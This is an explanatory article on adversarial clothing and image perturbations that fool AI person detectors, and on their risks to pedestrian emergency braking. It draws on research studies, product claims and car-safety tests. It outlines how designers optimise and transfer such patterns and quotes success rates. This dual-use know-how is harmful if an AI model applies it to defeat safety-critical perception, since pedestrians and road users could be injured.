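# Anti-surveillance clothing, image cloaks and data poisoning: what happens when they fool safety systems

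## What is a protective perturbation, and what is safety-critical perception?

A protective perturbation is a change to clothing, an object or an image, made by or for the person it protects, so that an AI system misreads it. One example is Digital Camouflage, a shirt the artist Simon Weckert released in 2026. Its blurred green and pink shapes hide the wearer from software that finds people in camera footage. Weckert designed it in response to AI-equipped police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a subway stop in Berlin. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying it in front of a demonstration camera. The software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box disappeared when the reporter held up the shirt and returned when the reporter lowered it.

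The same wearer also crosses roads, where many cars use a camera to detect pedestrians and brake for them. Pedestrian detection in a car is safety-critical perception, meaning machine sensing whose failure can injure someone. Street cameras and cars often rely on the same kind of software. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving, robotics and surveillance together as uses of real-time object detection. The art platform Cifra's entry on the shirt, *Digital Camouflage*, says the pattern confuses "autonomous systems", among other things. Weckert's own *Digital Camouflage* (2026) makes narrower claims. It reports tests against YOLO, an open-source family of object detectors, but none on a car, and warns that results vary with the model, distance, angle and lighting. It makes no claim about any system that a government has deployed.

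### How a detector turns pixels into boxes

A camera image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic steps whose settings come from training on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. Weckert explains in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that the early layers respond to edges, contrasts and texture, and the deeper ones to part-like patterns such as a head-and-shoulders silhouette or the proportion of limbs to torso. The network holds statistics about how people looked in the training pictures rather than a definition of a human being, so a pattern that doesn't fit those statistics can change the result.

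The last layers turn these patterns into boxes. In YOLO26, the version Jocher and colleagues describe, one set of output layers produces 8,400 candidate predictions for each image. Each candidate has four numbers that define a rectangle, plus a score for every class of object the model can detect, such as "person" or "bus". A clean-up step then removes boxes that duplicate a higher-scoring one. The default output layers skip that step and return at most 300 detections, each with four numbers for the box, one for the score and one for the class.

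The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely the box is to hold an object of that class. Detectors usually compute it by passing the raw output for each class through a sigmoid, a function that converts any number to one in that range, according to *Confidence*, a glossary entry from Ultralytics, the company that makes YOLO26. A detection must then reach a set score, called the confidence threshold, before the system acts on it. By default, YOLO26 keeps boxes that score above 0.25.

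Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a pedestrian in a plain coat a score of 0.92. The pedestrian changes into a patterned shirt and the score falls to 0.31. The software discards the box, so the next component, such as an alarm or a braking controller, receives the same empty list as it would for an empty street. The detector still produces a weak candidate, with its raw output for "person" down from about 2.4 to about −0.8. At YOLO26's default threshold of 0.25, the software would have kept the box.

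So whether a shirt works depends partly on the detection threshold someone chose. A lower threshold recovers faint, small and half-hidden people but causes more false alarms. Ultralytics' *Understand Object Detection*, a training course, recommends setting it by weighing the consequences of a miss against those of a false alarm, which differ for a surveillance operator and a carmaker. A car may be hit from behind if it brakes hard for nothing, but it may kill a pedestrian it misses. Some systems use two thresholds and pass detections that score between them to a person, a second model or another sensor. Scores match real hit rates only in a calibrated model, and Ultralytics notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.31 shouldn't be read as a 31% chance that someone is there.

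### Adversarial examples

The pattern on Weckert's shirt makes its wearer an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the classic version the change is too small for a human viewer to notice. Let x be the image, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maker then looks for the change δ that solves

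maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives 16/255 as a common and rather generous limit in research. Under this limit, no colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The modern method dates to 2013, when two groups independently found such changes by following the model's gradient, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The simplest technique, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel in that direction by the full allowance, ε. Later techniques take many smaller steps and bring the result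 back within the limit after each one.

A pattern on a shirt has different limits. Passers-by may notice it, but it can cover only the cloth, and it has to keep working as the distance, angle, light and folds change. Designers therefore simulate many views of a pattern and search for the pattern with the lowest average "person" score across those views, a technique called expectation over transformation. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, one of the works Weckert credits, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) average over whole walking videos instead of optimising frame by frame.

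Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the pattern has to defeat several boxes at different scales. *VFACamou* (2026), a design for clothing that evades drone-mounted detectors, argues that lowering the "person" score may not be enough, because the detector may still place an accurate box around the person. It therefore also counts a box with some other label as a success. For a car, a wrong label could be very different from no box at all, since a mislabeled box still marks an obstacle in the lane.

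### Evasion and data poisoning

All of these techniques are forms of evasion, which means they fool a trained model when someone uses it. Data poisoning alters training data so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, sorts anti-surveillance tools into these two categories. Eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition are evasion, while TensorClog, which alters images to reduce the accuracy of models that learn from them, is poisoning.

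Evasive clothing and poisoned pictures carry different safety risks. An evasive shirt affects only the cameras that film it, and only while somebody wears it. A poisoned picture has no effect until a developer trains a model on it and deploys that model, but it could then harm people who had nothing to do with the picture. It could affect a car's brakes only if it got into the training data for that car's software.

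Clothing designed to fool a deployed model can also affect how later models are trained. Smart notes that developers may periodically retrain a deployed model on recent data, so footage of a patterned shirt could end up in a training set. If a human labeller marks the wearer as a person, the footage provides a small amount of adversarial training, a defence in which developers deliberately add adversarial examples with their correct labels. If an automatic labeller misses the wearer, the footage trains the new model to ignore people who dress that way.

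### Detecting a person and recognising a face

Person detection determines whether a human is present in an image, but not who it is. Face recognition matches a face to a known identity. Press coverage often confuses the two. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* presents such clothing as a defence against face recognition, but its example is patterns that make AI mistake people for animals or objects, which is a failure of person detection.

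Tools against face recognition pose little direct threat to braking systems, because braking for a pedestrian does not require identifying them. Glasses that prevent a match with a face database leave the rest of the body unchanged, so a pedestrian detector should still detect the wearer. Clothing against person detection, however, targets the function that the brakes depend on. It also does not guarantee anonymity, since a garment such as Weckert's shirt leaves the face bare, and a system that searches for faces directly may still match it.

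### Why a pattern made for one model can fool another

Weckert could tune the pattern against YOLO because anyone can download YOLO and read its scores. Outsiders cannot do this with the police system in Berlin, and carmakers rarely publish their detectors. A pattern tuned on YOLO can fool those systems only through transfer, the tendency of a pattern made against one model to fool another. Designers usually build the perturbation on a substitute model whose workings they can fully access, then try it on the real target.

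Transfer happens because models that learn the same task from similar data rely on similar cues. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which different models had overlapping boundaries between answers, so an input altered to cross a boundary in one model tends to cross it in another. They also mention that adversarial examples in general may arise because models use features that do not correspond to anything in human perception. Two models trained on the same pictures could easily learn the same features.

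Perturbations are most likely to transfer between similar models. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), they transferred readily between a smaller and a larger version of the same image classifier, because the two had learned very similar features. A Gizmodo reporter reproduced the effect of Weckert's shirt with a detector running in a web browser. The check was informal, and the reporter described the detector as similar to YOLO, which made transfer more likely.

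Similar architecture only partly explains transfer, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between models of the same architecture when developers had hardened only one against attack, and stronger transfer between hardened models of different architectures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, mattered more for one of the two attack methods it compares, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for the other. The study trained each detector only once, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

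Both studies also warn that transfer results can mislead. An attack may fail to transfer only because the substitute model was a poor match for the target, so a carmaker could not treat the failure as proof that its detector is robust. A successful transfer doesn't prove that the models share a weakness, because a large enough change spoils the picture for any model. Similarly, an adversarial shirt might lower a detector's score simply because its loud pattern breaks up the torso, so a fair test needs an ordinary loud shirt for comparison.

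### The tools and the systems at stake

There are three kinds of protective perturbation. Clothing and vehicle wraps carry patterns that work by evasion. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes a garment whose pattern stays hidden until the wearer switches on the heating in the cloth. Image cloaks, such as Fawkes for faces and Glaze for artistic style, make small changes to a picture to stop AI from learning the face or style from it. Artists' poisoning tools, such as Nightshade, aim to teach an image generator false associations.

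Safety-critical perception systems, by contrast, have to find people to avoid hurting them or to help them. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance system that brakes when it predicts a collision. eDriving reports research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety which found that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but had a negligible effect on dark roads. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. Such systems already respond to what people wear. CarExpert describes how an Arizona man stopped several Waymo robotaxis with a picture of a stop sign on his T-shirt. The shirt added an object to the scene but did not hide the man.

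Mobile robots and drones depend on the same technology. *YOLO26* (2025) recommends the detector for drones and embedded robots because it runs fast on modest hardware. The conflict is especially awkward for a search-and-rescue drone, because the person on the ground wants to be found. If a walker bought a patterned jacket for the city and got lost while wearing it, the drone could fail to detect them, which is the effect *VFACamou* sets out to achieve.

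A missed detection does not always lead to an accident. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patterned clothing on simulated pedestrians against a complete driving system. A single pedestrian did not affect the car in any of 10 runs, while two pedestrians moving in coordination forced it to stop in up to half of the runs. Attacks on driving systems often fail in this way because the car keeps moving and the pattern fools the detector only briefly. But the simulation counted forced stops, and failing to force a stop is poor evidence of how often a car would overlook someone.

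People who use these tools generally don't intend to endanger anyone. Weckert presents the shirt as a visible objection to being read by machines. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) describe the "dual use of adversarial examples". They want dissidents to be able to evade face detection with special glasses, but they also discuss stickers that make a car misread a stop sign. The research behind the shirts also has mixed purposes. Zhou and colleagues treat adversarial clothing as an attack that creates safety and privacy risks, while Weckert cites their work in support of a privacy garment. According to Northeastern University's *This T-shirt could make you invisible to deep neural networks*, the makers of an earlier adversarial T-shirt wanted to find weaknesses in these networks to fix them.

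The detector receives only pixels, so its output doesn't depend on why a pattern was made. Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas have warned that a pattern on the back of a stopped bus could make a collision-avoidance system classify the bus as a shopping bag. The car behind would be in the same danger whether a saboteur put the pattern there or a passenger-privacy campaign paid for it as an advertisement.

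## How does anti-surveillance clothing work, and how well?

Anti-surveillance clothing carries a pattern that a computer has repeatedly adjusted until a person detector gives the wearer a low score. In tests of printed garments, detectors have missed the wearer in anywhere from under 15% to over 90% of video frames. Nearly all of these tests used open-source detectors that the designers could study, and many placed the camera only a few metres away. Although the results are good evidence that the method works, they provide little evidence that a particular shirt would hide its wearer from cameras on a real street.

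### How designers optimise a pattern

Weckert told Dezeen that the basic process is to generate a candidate pattern, show it to the detector, measure how confidently the detector still identifies a person, adjust the pattern and repeat. Designers who have the detector's code can use its gradient to choose each adjustment instead of guessing.

The pattern also has to keep working while its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, looked for the pattern δ that solves

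minimise (1/M) Σᵢ E[f(xᵢ′)] + λ g(δ)

The researchers first filmed people walking in a T-shirt with a checkerboard printed on it. M is the number of video frames, 2,003 in their training set, and xᵢ′ is frame i with the candidate pattern pasted over the checkerboard. Software uses the corners of the checkerboard to measure how the cloth bends in each frame, then bends the pattern to match. It also converts the colours to those a printer can produce, and randomly varies the size, rotation, brightness and blur. E is the average over these random changes.

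The aim is to lower f, which for YOLOv2, an early version of YOLO, is the highest "person" score of any box, because a single box above the threshold is enough to detect the wearer. The last term keeps the pattern printable. In it, g(δ), called total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for speckled patterns, whose fine detail would blur in print or at a distance. λ sets how much weight smoothness gets relative to the score.

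Averaging a detector's scores over several views can change which pattern ranks best. Suppose the detector's confidence that it sees a person is 0.05 from the front and 0.85 from the side for pattern A, and 0.30 and 0.35 for pattern B. B has the lower average, 0.325 against 0.45. At a detection threshold of 0.4, B hides the wearer in both views, while A works only from the front. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.25, B fails in both views and A still works from the front.

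Anti-surveillance clothing works much better when its design accounts for folds in the cloth. When Xu and colleagues left the bending out of their calculation, success against YOLOv2 in simulation fell from 74% to 48%. In a similar comparison with printed clothes, Zhou and colleagues' outfit escaped detection in 86.2% of frames when they had simulated the fabric's movement during design, and in 56.6% when they had not. They also gave extra weight to the frames with the highest "person" scores, because the wearer is most likely to be detected in those frames.

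### From face paint to patterned cloth

Early designers worked without this kind of optimisation. CV Dazzle, a project the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010, used asymmetric make-up and hairstyles to stop software from finding a face. The name comes from the zigzag "dazzle" paint on First World War ships. The project targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, which ran a series of simple tests on an image for light and dark areas. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hobbyist's guide to a newer clothing project, rates CV Dazzle's effect as moderate in daylight and low against digital biometrics.

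In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium optimised a colourful patch to hide people from a person detector. Futurism told readers they could print one and hang it around their neck. The researchers had demonstrated the patch on cardboard, which kept the pattern flat. Xu and colleagues made a patch by the same method, printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. It fooled the detector YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

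The researchers' own T-shirt, from Northeastern University, did better than the patch, fooling YOLOv2 in 57% of frames overall. The rate was 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% with people and places absent from the training videos. Against Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, the shirt succeeded in 47% of frames overall, compared with 14% for the patch. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and also found a person in ordinary clothes, which rules out frames where the detector was working badly.

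But the shirt worked well only within about 20° of face-on and 4 metres of the camera. Success dropped sharply at 30°, where the body hid part of the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, success fell to 32%. Xu and colleagues also used a confidence threshold of 0.7 instead of YOLO26's default of 0.25, so a wearer detected with a confidence of 0.5 counted as hidden.

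In 2022, Hu and colleagues addressed the problem of viewing angle with AdvTexture, a pattern that repeats across the whole garment so that whichever part faces the camera carries it. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this coverage in a simulation against YOLOv5. A single patch in the style of Thys and colleagues succeeded 12.6% of the time, and the same patch repeated over all the clothing succeeded 62.1% of the time. Full coverage raised AdvTexture's success rate from 39.1% to 96.9%. A random camouflage print with no optimisation succeeded 12.8% of the time, so the single patch was no better than ordinary clothing with a busy pattern.

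### What the newest designs achieve

AdvTiles is an August 2026 design for a T-shirt and trousers. Wang and colleagues assemble the pattern from small square tiles. A computer adjusts the shapes inside each tile and selects which tile goes in each position. Penalties for mismatched edges and colours keep the pattern looking like ordinary camouflage. They trained the pattern on a 3D model of a person placed in street scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, with rain, sun, dusk and night added by software.

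In simulation, AdvTiles evaded YOLOv5 in 97.5% of cases and averaged 86.2% across several detectors. Wang and colleagues then had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. The printed outfit succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues repeated AdvTexture and another earlier pattern over the whole garment, both came within a percentage point of AdvTiles in simulation, but they look much less like normal clothes.

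The garment in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* looks like a plain black T-shirt until it is heated. Battery-powered pads warm the cloth to about 30 °C, and within 50 seconds a black dye turns clear and uncovers the pattern. The warm pads also form shapes that confuse detectors using thermal cameras. The paper reports a success rate above 80%, at a threshold of 0.5, for wearers filmed in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. The effect lasted up to about 30 metres and within 35° of face-on. Farther away, the printed pattern became too small and blurred to work, but the thermal one still worked.

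That headline figure may overstate how well the shirt works against an ordinary camera. When the team digitally added its patterns to a standard set of visible-light pedestrian photographs, success ranged from 38.4% to 54.4%, depending on the detector. On a thermal set, it ranged from 80.2% to 88.6%. The filmed tests used only the ten patterns that had done best on the computer, which could explain part of the difference between the filmed and digital results. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Military Science worked on both this shirt and AdvTiles, and the two papers share several authors, so their results are not fully independent.

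The most informative figures on staying hidden for more than an instant come from Zhou and colleagues, who made a shirt, trousers and hat, tuned them to fool the YOLOv3 detector and recorded 200 video clips. On average, the detector missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, but it missed the wearer throughout in only 39.6% of clips. In the rest, it found the wearer at least once, which may be enough to raise an alert or start tracking.

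The two percentages also suggest that failures come in runs. If each frame were an independent 86.2% chance, a wearer would almost never get through a hundred frames undetected. The pattern evidently works for a whole clip under some combinations of light, angle and movement, and fails repeatedly under others. Without the hat, success fell to 61.7% of frames. Zhou and colleagues designed the outfit for cameras that look down at 40° to 70°, as a camera on a pole or ceiling might, which is a much steeper view than a car has.

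### Products and public demonstrations in 2026

Shoppers can already buy anti-surveillance clothing. *‘Adversarial clothing’* (Hill, 2026) quotes Nick Tidball, a co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, who thinks it could be about to go mainstream. Experts in the article caution that how well it works depends on the surveillance system and the conditions.

The product with the most testing behind it comes from noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City. He trained a model that generates a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts based on the result. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen says the patterns can defeat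 all eleven open-source models in the test set. These include software used in systems associated with Flock licence-plate readers, Axon body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI.

One sweatshirt does not necessarily defeat all eleven models. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me" and that the search is now for one pattern that works on many. The models also do different jobs. hamradio.my lists five person detectors, including YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. Success against the person detectors would not carry over to the other six.

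One of the five person detectors came from the firmware of commercial cameras already in use, so it is the closest of the five to a real surveillance product. hamradio.my reports that full-coverage patterns hid simulated people from it in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%, compared with 90% for YOLOv5. The project also tests a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts its success rate, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body. The 61.7% appears to be the rate before that subtraction.

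In the project's first public test, in August 2026, Swearingen and the video company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. The test was tied to the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch. When TechSpot reported this three days later, Donut Media had not yet released its video, so the claim rested on Swearingen's word. Even with the video, a test of one car and one type of camera could not establish a success rate. The pattern also doesn't stop the camera from recording, so anyone who reviews the footage will still see the car.

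Buyers backed the clothing without waiting for more evidence. Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* The range includes a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt in runs of 50. Each item has a pattern generated for one person, so a good result with one garment does not guarantee the same from the next.

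Weckert trained the shirt's pattern with the software that Hu and colleagues published for AdvTexture. The artist attributes the effect to a combination of saturated colour transitions, which set off strong responses in the network's early layers, and overlapping shapes, which break up the outline of the body. Weckert photographed and filmed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, but the detection boxes in the demonstrations come from a generic YOLO program, not from the police system.

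Koebler only held the shirt up in front of the camera. Cloth held up this way has fewer folds and hides more of the person than a worn shirt, so this was an easier test than a walk across the square. Weckert says the shirt is not a tool for evading the police and does not guarantee anonymity.

Other sellers have claimed more. The Italian label Cap_able says its clothes make wearers invisible to facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. The same article reports that NtechLab, a facial-recognition company, replied that its technology works anyway. Both companies have something to sell, and neither statement is a test result, but NtechLab's is plausible because Cap_able's designs leave the face uncovered. Dezeen mentions a test of knitwear, apparently Cap_able's, on YOLO, but YOLO is an object detector, so the test doesn't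 cover facial recognition.

The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. Schneier sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. This criticism is fair for most of the products, although the research garments show that the underlying effect is real. Schneier also quotes the commentator Bell, who agrees that nobody has properly tested these products but values them as a visible sign of resistance, which they can be even if cameras still detect the wearer.

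### Why laboratory results do not predict street performance

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each team chooses its own detector, threshold and camera positions. Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran simulations of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, an earlier camouflage-style pattern. Zhou and colleagues found success rates of 80.7% for AdvTexture and 40.8% for AdvCaT. Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 39.1% for AdvTexture when it did not cover the whole garment.

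In one demonstration of the heated T-shirt, the wearer's score fell from about 0.85 to below 0.4. That counted as hidden at the team's threshold of 0.5, but it might not at YOLO26's default. Outsiders rarely know what threshold a police force or a shop has chosen.

Distance is a further problem, and it affects plain clothes as well. Wang and colleagues simulated several designs at up to 9 metres, with these success rates:

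| Distance | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 40.8% | 24.0% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 33.5% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

As distance increases, the optimised patterns become less effective because their details appear smaller, while the detector misses more people in random camouflage because small figures are harder to find. The advantage of AdvTiles over random camouflage therefore falls from 79 percentage points at 3 metres to 29 at 9 metres, where AdvCaT does slightly worse than random camouflage. Many street cameras film people from more than 9 metres away.

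Viewing angle has a similar effect. When the simulated person was seen directly from the side, random camouflage hid them 49.3% of the time. Five of the seven optimised designs did worse, probably because most of them cover less of the body. Without random camouflage as a comparison, a team could wrongly credit its own pattern with the detector's misses at this angle.

Designs that work in simulation can fail on a real person. In *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap*, an engineer at Two Six Technologies, a US technology company, describes two that did, one made with duct tape and one with cardboard squares. The materials wrapped, bent and cast shadows in ways the simulation had not captured, and the cardboard did not stay facing the camera.

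Physical tests can miss this variation too if they use only a few similar people. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of such experiments, found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight or the way the clothes were worn, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020). The reviewers wanted future tests to include different body shapes and mobility aids. They also criticised researchers whose public claims go beyond what they tested, warning that people may wear these designs to protect themselves and could be in serious danger if the designs fail. A protester who goes to a demonstration only because they trust such a shirt would be worse off if it failed than if they had never owned it, because they would otherwise have stayed away.

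### How a software update can undo a pattern

A camera operator can replace the detector overnight, but a pattern already printed on a garment can't be changed to match. The pattern then works only to the extent that it also fools the new detector.

A pattern tuned to fool one detector may work poorly on another. In simulation, Xu and colleagues' patterns fooled the detector they were tuned on in 61% to 74% of frames, but a different one in only 10% to 13%. Newer designs do better. The printed outfit by Zhou and colleagues, tuned on YOLOv3, still succeeded in 84.1% of frames on YOLOv8, although this fell to 62.8% on Deformable DETR, which uses a different type of neural network. A version of AdvTiles tuned on YOLOv8 reached 63.2% on YOLO26, which gives a rough idea of how well it might work after an operator upgraded from YOLOv8 to YOLO26. The same pattern scored 97.2% on another detector,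 FCOS, so changing the software does not always help the operator.

Operators can also use the patterns for adversarial training. Swearingen keeps noRecognition's strongest designs off the internet for this reason, but that protection weakens once customers wear them in front of cameras. Anyone can use Weckert's method, so camera manufacturers could generate large numbers of similar patterns to train on. Such training is not guaranteed to work. In one paper Weckert credits, a single set of clothes defeated several defences. Operators could lower the threshold instead, which would be quicker.

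The wearer would get no warning of any of this. Weckert says that even the manufacturer of the system at Kottbusser Tor remains secret. Someone who wears the shirt there cannot tell whether it still works or whether an update has made it ineffective.

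## Do ordinary clothes already defeat automatic brakes?

Tests in the United States and Germany have found that some production cars slow down at night for a mannequin in dark clothes but brake late, or not at all, when it wears reflective strips. Roadworkers, rescue crews and schoolchildren wear such strips so that drivers will notice them. The strips were not designed to fool machines, unlike the patterns on anti-surveillance clothing.

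The strips are retroreflective, so they send light back towards its source. A driver sits close to the headlights, so a strip that looks dull grey by day looks very bright at night. The camera for automatic emergency braking (AEB) is usually behind the windscreen, where it receives much the same light as the driver's eyes.

### Three cars and four outfits

The most detailed results come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult-sized mannequin crossed its path at a right angle.

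The mannequin wore one of four outfits: a black sweatshirt and trousers, a retroreflective jacket with black trousers, the black outfit with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints, or a white sweatshirt and trousers. The layout of the strips was similar to that on roadworkers' clothing, which is bright orange or yellow rather than black. The researchers used light towers to set the average light level at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. They tested every combination of outfit and light level with low beams, and also tested the black outfit with high beams on the unlit road.

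They measured how much speed each car lost before it reached the mannequin. A reduction of 100% means that it stopped in time, and one of 40% means that it was still moving at 24 km/h. The IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives these averages for the runs with low beams:

| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
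|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
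| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for the mannequin in reflective strips, whatever the lighting. The Honda's result on the unlit road doesn't show whether the strips made a difference, because with low beams it didn't slow for any outfit. The Mazda's results at 20 lux are much better evidence. When the mannequin wore plain black, the car slowed by 84% on average, from 40 km/h to about 6 km/h. When the researchers added strips to the same clothes, it hit the mannequin at the full 40 km/h.

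The other outfits had less consistent effects. The reflective jacket helped the Mazda on the unlit road and at 10 lux, but at 20 lux the car did better with plain black. The Honda did not slow for the jacket at any light level. It slowed by 95% for white clothing at 10 lux, but by only 62% in the brighter light at 20 lux. The best outfit depended on the car and the street lighting, so a pedestrian could not have used these results to choose what to wear.

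The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run except one, when the mannequin wore reflective strips at 10 lux and the car slowed by more than 80% before hitting it. Reflective strips therefore don't defeat every AEB system. The Forester compares the views of two forward-facing cameras to measure distance without relying on radar, but three cars are too few to show whether this explains its results.

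Overall, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The Honda and Mazda figures overstate the effect of clothing, since both cars also performed poorly when the mannequin wore plain black on a dark road. That fits the earlier IIHS finding that pedestrian AEB has had a negligible effect on crashes on dark roads. With the mannequin in black, high beams raised the average speed reduction to 40% for the Honda and 68% for the Mazda.

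The averages come from few runs. If one collision amounts to 2%, the Subaru made roughly 50 runs, or about four for each combination of clothing and light. With so few runs, chance could explain a ten-point gap between two outfits, but it is much less likely to explain why two cars failed to slow for the strips at three light levels.

The Honda failed even though the IIHS had already rated its night-time pedestrian braking "advanced", one step below the Subaru's "superior". The IIHS had not rated the Mazda's night-time braking. The mannequins in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a buyer who checked the rating would have learned nothing about how the car responds to reflective clothing.

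### AAA's tests with roadside workers' clothing

In 2025, AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four cars by driving them at 25 mph towards a robotic adult dummy crossing a closed course, by day and by night. The dummy wore either ordinary non-reflective clothes or the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance workers. AAA has an interest in that clothing because it sends such workers out every day. Vehicles killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year in the United States between 2020 and 2024.

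AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of AAA's night-time tests, up from zero in 2019. High-visibility clothing had effects that ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so an average over the four cars would be of little use in predicting whether a particular one would avoid a tow-truck driver wearing it.

Streetsblog USA's *'Embarrassment': Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* reports that the Toyota Camry scored highest and the Chevrolet Malibu lowest, although every car avoided at least one collision in six runs. The 2024 Honda Accord was among those that did worse when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing. Two organisations have now found this problem in two Honda models, a year apart, but that is not enough to show that the models share a fault.

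Both US test programmes used a speed at which braking is relatively easy. Streetsblog USA reports that more than 80% of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 happened on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, and that other studies have found pedestrian AEB less effective at higher speeds. The same cars would therefore probably do worse than AAA's 60% on the roads where most pedestrians die.

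### ADAC's tests of six current cars

ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, extended the question to newer cars and to children. The title of its October press release announcing the results, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), calls them a "dangerous safety gap". The cars were the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra.

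All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, reports that almost all reacted too late or not at all when the dummy wore standardised reflective workwear, the kind that road maintenance and rescue crews use.

The results for children were just as lopsided. Every car detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all the systems failed when the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag. When the reflectively dressed dummy ran into the road from behind a parked car, only the Mercedes detected it and avoided a collision. The Tesla, BYD, Hyundai, Dacia and Opel all failed.

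The Mercedes's result with the workwear is less certain. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) describes the Mercedes as the only car that responded properly to every obstacle, but the German reports credit it only with responding properly to the child.

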